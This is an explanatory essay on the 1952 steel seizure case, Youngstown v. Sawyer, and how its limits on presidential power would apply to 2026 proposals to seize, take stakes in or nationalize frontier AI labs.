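# Youngstown and the limits on presidential seizure or nationalization of frontier AI labs

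## The steel seizure case of 1952 and its test for presidential power

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading American decision on whether a president can take over private businesses without a statute. President Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Six of the nine justices held that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The case would be the first legal obstacle for a president who wanted to take over a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) without a new statute. Such a takeover became less remote in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and a Commerce Department order took two of the company's models offline.

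A seizure here means the government taking possession or control of private property without the owner's consent. Truman's lawyers defended his seizure of the steel mills by claiming "inherent power", meaning power that a president draws directly from the Constitution, without an act of Congress.

### The seizure

The Korean War began in June 1950. Truman sent American troops without asking Congress to declare war, and that December he proclaimed a national emergency. Late in 1951, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on a new contract, and the union gave notice that it would strike at the end of the year. On December 22, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed the strike. On March 20, 1952, the Board recommended terms that the union accepted but the companies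 refused. Truman blamed the companies, which had just finished their most profitable year in more than three decades, according to Annenberg Classroom's *A Decision to Limit Presidential Power*.

The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. On April 8, a few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Daily operations changed little. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States, the existing managements kept collecting and paying out money in the companies' names, and shareholders could still receive dividends. But Sawyer could now set the terms of employment and keep possession of the mills until he judged that national defense no longer required it.

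Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21 that Congress could reject it. Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 the federal district court in Washington ordered Sawyer to give up the plants (Annenberg Classroom dates Judge David Pine's ruling a day earlier), and the court of appeals suspended that injunction within hours. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills promptly. The union struck for 53 days and settled within a cent of what the government's arbitrators had recommended. Truman later insisted that the strike had left soldiers in Korea short of ammunition.

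### The statutes Truman left unused

Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized his seizure of the steel mills. But three statutes covered closely related matters, and most of the justices who ruled against him relied heavily on them.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed the president to appoint a board of inquiry when a strike threatened national health or safety, and then to ask a court to halt the strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he had to report to Congress. Truman had vetoed the Act as unfair to labor, Congress had overridden him, and he had publicly promised never to use it. His lawyers argued that the union had already delayed its strike by 99 days, longer than a court could have halted it under the Act.

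The Act's legislative history hurt Truman's case more than its procedures did. In 1947, while considering the bill, the House rejected by more than three to one an amendment that would have let the president seize any industry where a stoppage endangered public health and security. Senator Robert Taft explained that he would not enact a seizure power in advance, and that if a real emergency came, Congress could pass a law for that emergency only.

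The Selective Service Act of 1948 did contain a seizure power. The president could place a compulsory order for goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and he could take immediate possession of the plant if the producer "refuses or fails" to fill the order. Earlier versions had covered only a producer who refused. Adding "fails" seems to extend the power to an owner who is willing to deliver but whose workers have walked out, which was roughly the situation in steel. Truman, however, placed no compulsory orders.

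That left the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president put defense orders first and allocate goods and services. In 1952 it also let him requisition equipment and acquire real property through condemnation, the legal process by which the government takes property and pays for it. In its brief, the government dismissed this route as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Even if that was a fair objection to the DPA, it was a weak one to the Selective Service Act. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that in September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant the same day. The government never explained why it could not have done something similar with steel.

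### Black's opinion and the five concurrences

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, first addressed the government's argument that the companies should wait and sue for money later. He wrote that earlier cases made it doubtful whether owners could recover anything for an *unlawful* taking, and that nobody could reliably measure the damage from government operation of a going business. The courts could therefore decide at once whether the seizure was legal.

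Black held that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no act that authorized the order, and the government pointed to no clause that expressly granted the power. It relied instead on three clauses of Article II taken together, which vest "the executive Power" in the president, make him commander in chief, and require him to take care that the laws be faithfully executed. To support its reading of the commander-in-chief clause, the government cited cases on the broad powers of commanders in the field. Black granted that the "theater of war" might be an expanding concept, but he would not extend it to a labor dispute at home. Keeping the mills open, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

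The other two clauses did not authorize the seizure because executing laws is different from making them, and Black thought Truman had made one. The executive order was structured like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, set the policy out as a rule, and authorized an official to issue further regulations. The president could only recommend such a policy to Congress, which had the power to adopt it. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses on their own authority, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power.

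Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the matter "more complicated and flexible". In his view, a "systematic, unbroken" practice that Congress knew about and never questioned might serve as a gloss on the words "executive Power". His model was a 1915 case, *United States v. Midwest Oil*, in which presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years. He reviewed the earlier seizures of businesses and found no comparable practice. President Wilson had acted, or purported to act, under statutes. Of President Roosevelt's twelve seizures before Congress passed a wartime seizure law in June 1943, three had statutory backing and six came after Congress had declared war. The other three all took place within a six-month period in 1941.

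Frankfurter also counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had granted a power to seize, always with limits on its length, its occasion or its use. Given that history, he read the 1947 vote as a prohibition, as binding as if Congress had written it into the Act. He left open what a president could do if Congress had never legislated on the subject, and whether a short seizure might be lawful if it ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

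Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that seizing a plant, even for a week, is a taking under the Fifth Amendment, so the government owes just compensation. A permanent taking, he added, would amount to nationalizing the industry. Because only Congress can raise the revenue to pay compensation, Douglas concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterwards by ratifying it. Notes of the justices' private conference, which Annenberg Classroom reproduces, show him explicitly rejecting Frankfurter's reservation about temporary seizures.

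Justice Robert Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general, and had defended one of those 1941 seizures himself. He began from the thought that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" according to where Congress stands, and sorted cases into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. His power is at its greatest, since he has his own plus all that Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
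2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more often than legal theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb": what the Constitution gives him, minus whatever it gives Congress over the same matter. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress has no say in the matter.

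The government conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first category. Jackson ruled out the second because Congress had not left seizure "an open field". It had passed the three statutes described above, each with its own conditions, and Truman had bypassed all of them. The steel seizure therefore fell into the third category. It conflicted with the implied will of Congress, since no statute expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill.

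Jackson was harshest about the military argument. Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own responsibility, and his lawyers reasoned that this gave him power to seize whatever the troops needed. Jackson found no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his control over the country by committing its forces abroad. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies. Jackson also did not think emergencies called for an unwritten power, since Congress could grant emergency powers by statute and had often done so. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such grants.

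The last two concurrences were narrower. Justice Harold Burton reasoned that Congress had prescribed procedures for this kind of emergency and had kept the choice of seizure for itself. He expressly did not decide what a president could do if an invasion were imminent or an attack threatened. Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In that case, Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports, but the navy, on the president's instructions, had captured one coming *from* a French port, and the justices held the capture unlawful. Clark reasoned that the president must follow a procedure Congress has laid down, but that without one his power "depends upon the gravity of the situation". He thought that power extensive in a grave enough emergency.

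### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began his dissent with the emergency, which the companies had hardly tried to dispute. American forces had fought in Korea for almost two years and suffered more than 108,000 casualties. The secretary of defense swore that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Since the war began, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid and passed a program to hold down prices. In Vinson's view, a strike would have wrecked the defense program, and ending the dispute by granting the companies a large price increase would have wrecked the price program. Truman was therefore executing the laws when he took temporary possession of the mills to save both programs. He told Congress the next morning and promised to abide by its decision. Vinson accused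 the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which the president can only send Congress a message.

Vinson then turned to history. Lincoln seized the railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington without a statute, and Congress later confirmed the power. Wilson took over industrial plants and the railroads. Roosevelt seized an aircraft factory, a shipbuilder and an aircraft parts plant before Pearl Harbor. Between Pearl Harbor and the 1943 Act, he seized five more industrial concerns and the nation's coal mines. In 1944 he took over properties of Montgomery Ward, a retailer. Vinson countered Justice Jackson by quoting the defense of the aircraft factory seizure that Jackson had given as Attorney General. He also quoted at length from the government's brief in *Midwest Oil*, which strongly defended presidential initiative. Its lead author, John W. Davis, was now arguing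 for the steel companies.

Jackson answered that the aircraft company had been under contract to the government, that its owners had all but consented, and that he was not bound by his own "earlier partisan advocacy". Frankfurter's count deals with most of the remaining examples, but not the three from 1941. Vinson's argument from the statutes was stronger. Taft-Hartley did not forbid seizure, and the companies admitted that its emergency procedures were optional. Congress had allowed seizure for something as minor as an unfilled order, which makes it hard to infer that it meant to forbid seizure when the whole defense program was at stake. The majority's best reply was the 1947 vote, but a rejected amendment is weaker evidence of a prohibition than a statute would be.

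None of the six justices in the majority based his vote on doubt about the emergency. At the justices' conference, Jackson said he would take the president's word on whether one existed, but he objected to how Truman had responded to it.

### Why Jackson's test outlived the others

Five justices signed Black's opinion, so his rule is formally the law of the case. But the six justices in the majority would have split on slightly different facts. If Congress had never passed a law on seizing industry, Black and Douglas would still have ruled against Truman, but Clark would have asked how grave the emergency was and might well have joined the three dissenters. Truman would then have needed one more vote from Frankfurter, Jackson or Burton, none of whose concurrences ruled out upholding the seizure in that situation.

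Jackson's opinion gave later judges a practical framework for cases where the Constitution is unclear, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* attributes the opinion's influence to this. The framework also accommodates most of the other concurrences. The history Frankfurter relied on helps to show whether Congress has consented, and the procedures that mattered to Burton and Clark help to show whether it has refused.

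The U.S. Supreme Court's fullest early application of the test came in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign-owned property in national emergencies. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to end American lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed about $3.4 million for work on an Iranian nuclear project, sued so that its case could continue. Justice William Rehnquist, who had clerked for Jackson during the steel case, wrote the opinion.

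Rehnquist placed cancelling court holds on Iranian property and transferring the assets in the first category, because IEEPA's text covered both actions. He found that neither IEEPA nor an 1868 law on hostages authorized suspending the lawsuits, but he upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled such claims by agreement with foreign governments, at least ten times since 1952. Congress had also created a standing procedure for distributing the proceeds and had not objected to the Iranian deal. Rehnquist added that cases fall along a spectrum from authorization to prohibition, "not neatly in one of three pigeonholes", and stressed that the ruling was narrow.

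Statutes that come close to a president's action without authorizing it can be evidence that Congress refused the power or that it consented. The justices read such statutes as refusal in the 1952 steel case, because Congress had voted down the seizure power, and as consent in the 1981 claims settlement case, because Congress had spent decades helping presidents settle foreign claims.

In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president in the third category. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that they were owed a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the president had compelling reasons, among them relations with foreign governments.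 But the treaties behind the ruling needed legislation before they could bind American courts, and the Senate had ratified them on that understanding. By trying to turn them into domestic law on his own, the president was acting against the implied will of the lawmakers. Roberts therefore placed the order in the third category, even though, as in 1952, no statute had expressly forbidden it.

A president can win even when acting against a statute, as *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* showed in 2015. The justices let the executive branch disregard a law on how passports should describe a birthplace in Jerusalem, because they held that the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone. Ibrahim (2017), in *The Dangers of Zivotofsky II*, calls it the first time the justices had upheld a president in the face of a congressional prohibition, and warns that later presidents could use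 it as a blueprint in national security. To justify seizing a private company on the same grounds, a president would have to show that Congress has no power over such seizures, which even Vinson did not claim in his *Youngstown* dissent.

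## What government control of an AI lab could mean, from partnership to seizure

A president who gained control of a frontier lab by agreement would not need to rely on a claim of inherent presidential power. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI, and it assumes something close to an agreement.

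### Aschenbrenner's Project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be leading an effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He called this effort The Project.

Aschenbrenner expected AI models to keep improving in large jumps until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close, with superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) soon after. A frightening demonstration might bring about that agreement sooner, perhaps a model that hacked critical systems or helped a novice make a bioweapon. Officials would then see superintelligence as a weapon that could decide a war, think that a lead of even a few months might matter, and conclude that no startup should hold such a weapon. In his view, private labs cannot stop Chinese spies from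 stealing their models, competition pushes them to rush past safety problems, and no chief executive should personally command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and The Project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, with superintelligence by 2030. His two precedents were the Covid response and the atomic bomb. In March 2020, Congress went from near indifference about Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb took longer, with Einstein writing to Roosevelt in 1939 and the full-scale effort starting in December 1941. Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, though much of the chapter argues that The Project is the only sane option.

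Aschenbrenner was vaguer about the Project's legal form. He wrote that it need not be "literal nationalization", though it might be. He thought a joint venture more likely, in which defense contracts or something similar would join the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, and he compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The comparison is only partly apt, because Boeing has its own managers and shareholders, competes with Lockheed for orders, and sells civilian jets freely, while the Project would merge the competitors, move a few hundred researchers to a secure site under constant monitoring, and postpone most civilian uses until the danger had passed. In a footnote, he offers a different comparison, to nuclear weapons. Private companies make components for these weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by that standard his Project would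 be unusually private.

He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He modeled this on the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, but giving up independence is a much larger concession than making promises about conduct. He thought Congress would "likely" have to take part, because the effort would cost trillions and because he wanted checks and balances. He noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, thought this should not happen again, and suggested that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials.

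He cited no statute or constitutional power. He wrote that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in", but he deferred the details. That may be enough for a forecast in which every lab cooperates, but he gave no reason to think the president could lawfully compel a lab that refused to join.

### Six forms of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies. People use it for arrangements as different as a share purchase and an armed takeover. Six of these arrangements differ in whether the company consents, whether the government needs public money, and whether the steel seizure ruling applies.

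| Form of control | Does the company consent? | Is public money needed? | Is *Youngstown* engaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or partnership | Yes | Yes, to pay for the work | No |
| Equity stake | Yes, if it sells or donates the shares | Only if the government buys them | No, if the consent is real |
| Agreed purchase of the whole company | Yes | Yes, the full price | No |
| Compelled contract | No | Yes, to pay for what the government orders | Yes; the president needs a statute that allows it |
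| Forced seizure | No | Yes, for compensation | Yes, directly |
| Shutdown order | No | Perhaps none | Yes, though the company keeps its property |

If a lab agrees to government control by signing a contract or selling itself, a court has no seizure to undo. Justice Jackson relied partly on consent to distinguish the 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant from Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Even if every shareholder in an AI lab wanted to sell, a president could not pay them without a vote in Congress, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* puts OpenAI's private valuation at more than $850 billion. Congress would have to approve that sum, as it would the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected The Project to cost. Justice Douglas's point about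 who must pay for a seizure applies equally to a friendly purchase.

The check is weaker for smaller sums. By June 2026 the government owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it often took them in exchange for federal money originally meant to be given without taking ownership. A president can therefore sometimes use money Congress has already approved to acquire shares. This worked for about a tenth of Intel, but it seems unlikely to work for an entire frontier lab.

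A purchase would be much cheaper if the lab were failing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning labs that fail in the financial markets into national laboratories under democratic control. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout of the industry should come with public ownership, as it thinks the 2008 bailouts should have. In both cases, the owners would have strong reasons to agree and Congress would probably be voting on a rescue anyway, so these are legally among the easiest routes to full ownership.

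### The proposals of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and make Americans partners "in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The stakes he described would be voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly raised the idea with the administration in 2025, and under one version OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay citizens. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part.

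The first figure for a government stake appeared on July 2. OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same, according to a Financial Times report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's stake would be worth more than $42 billion at its valuation. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

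A donated stake avoids both legal problems at first, because nobody takes the shares by force and the Treasury does not pay for them. But if the shares belong to the Treasury, sending their income to citizens means spending public money, which again requires congressional approval. This may be part of why Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, called the legal mechanism unclear.

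A 5 percent stake also wouldn't give the government much control by itself, but rights attached to the shares could change that. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an existing "golden share" that lets the government veto the closing of production facilities and certain other business decisions, and says it is unclear whether officials would seek something similar from AI companies. A very small shareholding that carried a veto over model releases could give the government as much influence as a regulator has.

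Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the government half the equity of large AI companies through a one-time tax payable only in newly issued shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each would have to issue as many new shares as already exist, which would halve existing owners' stakes. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the company's expense. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, bases the $7 trillion figure on the companies' current valuations.

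The Sanders bill would compel the companies far more than anything Trump or OpenAI described, but *Youngstown* would not block it. Congress would impose the tax, so a president who collected it would be acting with Congress's authorization, the strongest of Jackson's three categories, and shareholders could not argue that he had made the law himself. They could still argue that a tax of this kind is really a taking of their property. The bill is unlikely to become law, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

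Other proposals are closer to Aschenbrenner's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so private companies cannot be left to develop superintelligence as they do now. It also cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Aschenbrenner also suggested bringing in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries, on the model of the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The American side of such a partnership would still rest on contracts and appropriations.

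*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could create a single national project even if the companies objected. It would use the Defense Production Act to make them accept contracts, and its control over the distribution of materials and services to monopolize the computing power that frontier training requires. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model. The labs would keep their shareholders and their names, but the result could be close to nationalization in practice. If the Act does not allow this, a president who tried it would, like Truman, be acting without authority from Congress.

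### Consent under threat

The difficult cases are those where a company agrees because it fears the consequences of refusing. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order meant to keep them from foreign nationals. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration. The report of OpenAI's 5 percent offer came the following week, while both companies were preparing to go public and badly needed to know how the government would treat them.

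None of this proves that OpenAI made its offer out of fear. Altman had been discussing a public stake since 2025, long before the June order. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want the government as a part-owner to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Still, a company could sign the same agreement either to gain protection or to avoid punishment, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

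A court would have trouble too. The steel companies could challenge Truman's order, but a lab that signs an agreement has no order to challenge and would first have to persuade a judge that it had not signed freely. Much would probably depend on what the government had threatened. A president who says the government will stop buying a lab's products is bargaining, perhaps harshly, but one who threatens to seize the lab without any power to do so is using an unlawful act as leverage. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic falls between these two cases, because the statute is real but its reach is in dispute.

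*Youngstown* may therefore matter most before anyone goes to court. A lab whose lawyers expect to defeat a seizure can safely refuse a bad deal if the government has no other way to hurt it. But the government probably does have other ways to hurt a company that needs export licenses, federal customers and visas for its researchers.

### Should the government want control at all?

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both "hard" nationalization, which he defines as outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that an economy discovers which technologies work through competition among firms, and that a government with a share in AI companies would have to choose which firms and applications to support. He prefers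 broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. Axios raises a further concern about equity stakes, which is that the government would profit from an AI company's growth while also deciding whether to hold back its models.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of Thierer's general view. He calls himself a big believer in the private sector and says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry. They disagree about whether superintelligence is an ordinary technology. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* supports Thierer's view with a list of things armies depend on, such as electricity, steel, explosives and computing, that the government has mostly bought rather than taken over. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is nuclear weapons. The list is good evidence that military importance alone does not lead to government control, but weaker evidence about a technology that could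 let its owner overpower the state, as Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could.

The research group Convergence Analysis thinks full nationalization is unlikely, whether or not it would be wise. Its essay *Soft Nationalization* uses that term more broadly than Thierer does, to mean a gradual increase in government control through many separate measures, including oversight, security rules, limits on customers and shareholdings. The essay argues that even taking only the AI labs of Microsoft, Google and Meta would meet huge legal and political resistance, because each company was worth more than $1 trillion and had built its lab tightly into the rest of its business. This argument is persuasive for those three companies but less so for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not divisions of larger companies.

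A commenter named Akash replied that if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence, it would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. That seems right about Congress, which could quickly authorize a takeover if it were alarmed, but less clearly right about a president acting alone, since Truman lost before justices who largely accepted his account of the emergency. Convergence Analysis answered that the government could control a lab without owning any of it, by restricting cyber and weapons uses and keeping the technology from China. If so, the courts are more likely to hear cases about compelled contracts and shutdown orders than about another seizure like that of the steel mills.

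A takeover might also destroy what the government wanted. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government first forces access to an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then demands a version without the trained-in refusals and gets one, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people have stopped staying late. Three or four senior researchers quit within a month. Investors grow nervous, and the lab struggles to pay its enormous computing bills. By the time the government rescues it in return for board seats, the best models are being made elsewhere.

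This could happen because a frontier lab differs from a steel mill. The mills could run under federal control because their managers stayed and the process was known. A frontier lab has no settled process, and a few hundred people hold much of its knowledge. Many of them are already rich, and California law leaves them free to join a competitor. The government cannot make researchers try hard, even though it can replace a chief executive. Meta's experience suggests that money does not easily solve this, since it hired top researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, in jhallard's judgment, still had not regained a place among the leading labs.

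This thought experiment applies only to a government that wants the lab to keep producing the best models. A president who wants to stop a model doesn't need the staff's goodwill. The argument also weakens as the labs automate their own research, as jhallard concedes. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under pressure, while one run by 15 executives and a largely automated research operation would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government already knows how to deal with. For that reason, jhallard thinks the government may get further by waiting than by using force.

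## Seizing or shutting down a lab on the president's own authority

Suppose a president decides not to wait, takes over a frontier lab by executive order, and cites no statute. The argument that this is unlawful has three premises:

1. Taking over a lab is a seizure of private property.
2. No clause of the Constitution gives the president power to make such a seizure.
3. No act of Congress gives him that power either.

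Justice Black held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, so if all three premises are true, the order is invalid. The third is true here by assumption. The other two still need to be tested for an AI lab, which is not much like a steel mill.

### Is a takeover a seizure?

A lab's value lies in its computing clusters, its staff and its model weights (the file of numbers that a training run produces). The clusters are the easiest to seize, since they consist of land, buildings and chips. Labs also depend on outside suppliers of computing, with purchase commitments that jhallard puts at up to tens of billions of dollars, so an order might have to cover those companies too.

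Weights are a harder case because officials could copy the file and leave the lab with everything it had before. Government lawyers might then argue that nothing had been seized. That argument seems weak, because much of the weights' value comes from nobody else having them, and property does not have to be a physical object. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government can take copyrights, patents and corporate stock, and that it owes compensation when it does.

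The government can seize the things a lab's staff work with, but it can only hope that the staff stay. This affects what a court could do about a takeover, though it does not make the takeover any more lawful. When Truman returned the steel mills after 55 days, they could still make steel. jhallard describes several feedback loops that maintain a lab's position: customers' use of a model supplies training data for the next one, revenue and investment pay for computing, and better coding models speed up the research. A lab that won its case after two months would get its weights back, but perhaps not its researchers or its place at the frontier. Black's reason for letting the courts rule early, that the damage was too hard to measure, is therefore stronger for a lab.

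Supporters of a takeover see an advantage in acting first. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in the left-wing newsletter Forever Wars, recommends taking control of the companies' infrastructure so that the owners face "an uphill struggle" to reverse it.

### Does any clause grant the power?

Truman's lawyers relied on three clauses of Article II, and Justice Jackson rejected their argument on each. The lawyers read the grant of "the executive Power" as covering every executive power a government can have. Jackson found it hard to see why, in that case, the framers had listed specific powers, some of them trifling. He read the duty to take care that the laws be faithfully executed together with the Fifth Amendment, which protects property from being taken without due process of law. On that reading, the president's authority extends as far as the law does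 and no further.

Justice Jackson cited the Third Amendment against the argument that the commander-in-chief clause authorized the seizure. The amendment allows the army to quarter soldiers in private houses during a war only in a manner prescribed by law. If the president needs a statute to quarter soldiers in wartime, he presumably also needs one to seize a company.

The broad reading of Article II has since returned. Bednar (2025), in *The Meaning of Article II and 'Executive Power' to Trump*, quotes a Justice Department opinion that finds "pockets" of inherent presidential authority in domestic affairs as well as foreign ones. Some scholars reach a similar result by arguing that the president inherited a residue of the British Crown's powers. A president seizing a lab would probably start with these arguments. But most of the claims Bednar catalogs concern power over the government itself,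 such as firing officials, naming temporary ones and withholding money that Congress has appropriated, which is very different from power over a private company.

### Has Congress been silent, or has it refused?

Under Black's rule, it does not matter whether Congress has refused to authorize the seizure of a lab or has been silent. According to Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, the pivotal proposition of his opinion is that the president could not seize the mills without Congress because Congress could have ordered the seizure itself. Congress could surely order the seizure of a lab too. Under Jackson's test, however, a president is in a stronger position if Congress has been silent (the second category) than if it has refused (the third).

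The 1947 House vote that hurt Truman's case is weak evidence that Congress has denied the president power to seize a lab because its models are dangerous. The House rejected a power to seize industries where production might stop, and a president seizing a lab for safety would not be trying to keep it producing.

The lapse of Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is more relevant. Title II contained the requisition and condemnation powers that Truman's lawyers had called cumbersome, and Forever Wars says that Congress declined to renew it in 1953. Congress may have reconsidered letting presidents take property for defense, or it may have let an emergency power lapse because the Korean War was ending.

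Justice Frankfurter's survey of seizure laws gives some support to both readings. These powers usually ended by lapsing, but this also means that Congress normally leaves the president without them between emergencies. A lapse is still weaker evidence than a vote. The Second World War seizure power expired at the end of 1946, but Frankfurter found a prohibition in the 1947 vote, not in the earlier lapse.

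It may be more telling that Congress has since extended the DPA many times, most recently through September 2026 according to Lawfare, without restoring Title II. Even Forever Wars, which advocates that the government come as close as it can to confiscating the AI industry, concedes that the Act may not permit outright nationalization and expresses hope that a clever congressional staffer will slip Title II back in.

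Congress has also never passed a law requiring a license to train or release a frontier model, but this is much weaker evidence. A bill can fail because members oppose it, cannot agree on the details, run out of time or think existing law is enough, and the failure alone doesn't show which reason applied. A president could even cite the failure in his favor, since Jackson wrote that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes enable, or even invite, a president to act. Licensing is also so much milder than seizure that Congress's failure to require it is poor evidence of its position on seizure.

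A forced takeover probably belongs in the third category, mainly because Congress has often attached conditions to seizure powers and has not restored this general one since it ended in 1953. A judge could reasonably put it in the second category, but the president would still have to point to some power of his own to justify the order.

### The best case for the president

Chief Justice Vinson's dissent would be an obvious but limited source of support for the president's lawyers. To satisfy Vinson, the president would have to take the lab only temporarily and leave the final decision to Congress, as Truman did. The president would also have to be executing existing laws, since Vinson stressed that Truman was not acting only on "his own notions of the public welfare". Vinson also dismissed hypothetical questions about seizing a single plant, because Truman had faced the loss of the country's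 entire basic steel production. A president who took one company because he thought superintelligence should not be in private hands would meet almost none of these conditions.

Justice Clark's concurrence is more useful to a president acting without Congress. Clark concluded that the president's power grows with the gravity of the emergency when Congress has laid down no procedure for handling it, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Taft-Hartley Act for runaway AI. He quoted Lincoln, who asked whether it was possible to lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution.

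Jackson replied that the framers knew about emergencies and, apart from allowing the suspension of habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion, gave the president no special powers to meet them. He suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend individual rights when public safety was in danger. German governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler obtained the last suspension, and the rights were never restored. For predicting how courts would rule, though, the stronger reply to Clark is that he wrote only for himself and later justices adopted Jackson's test.

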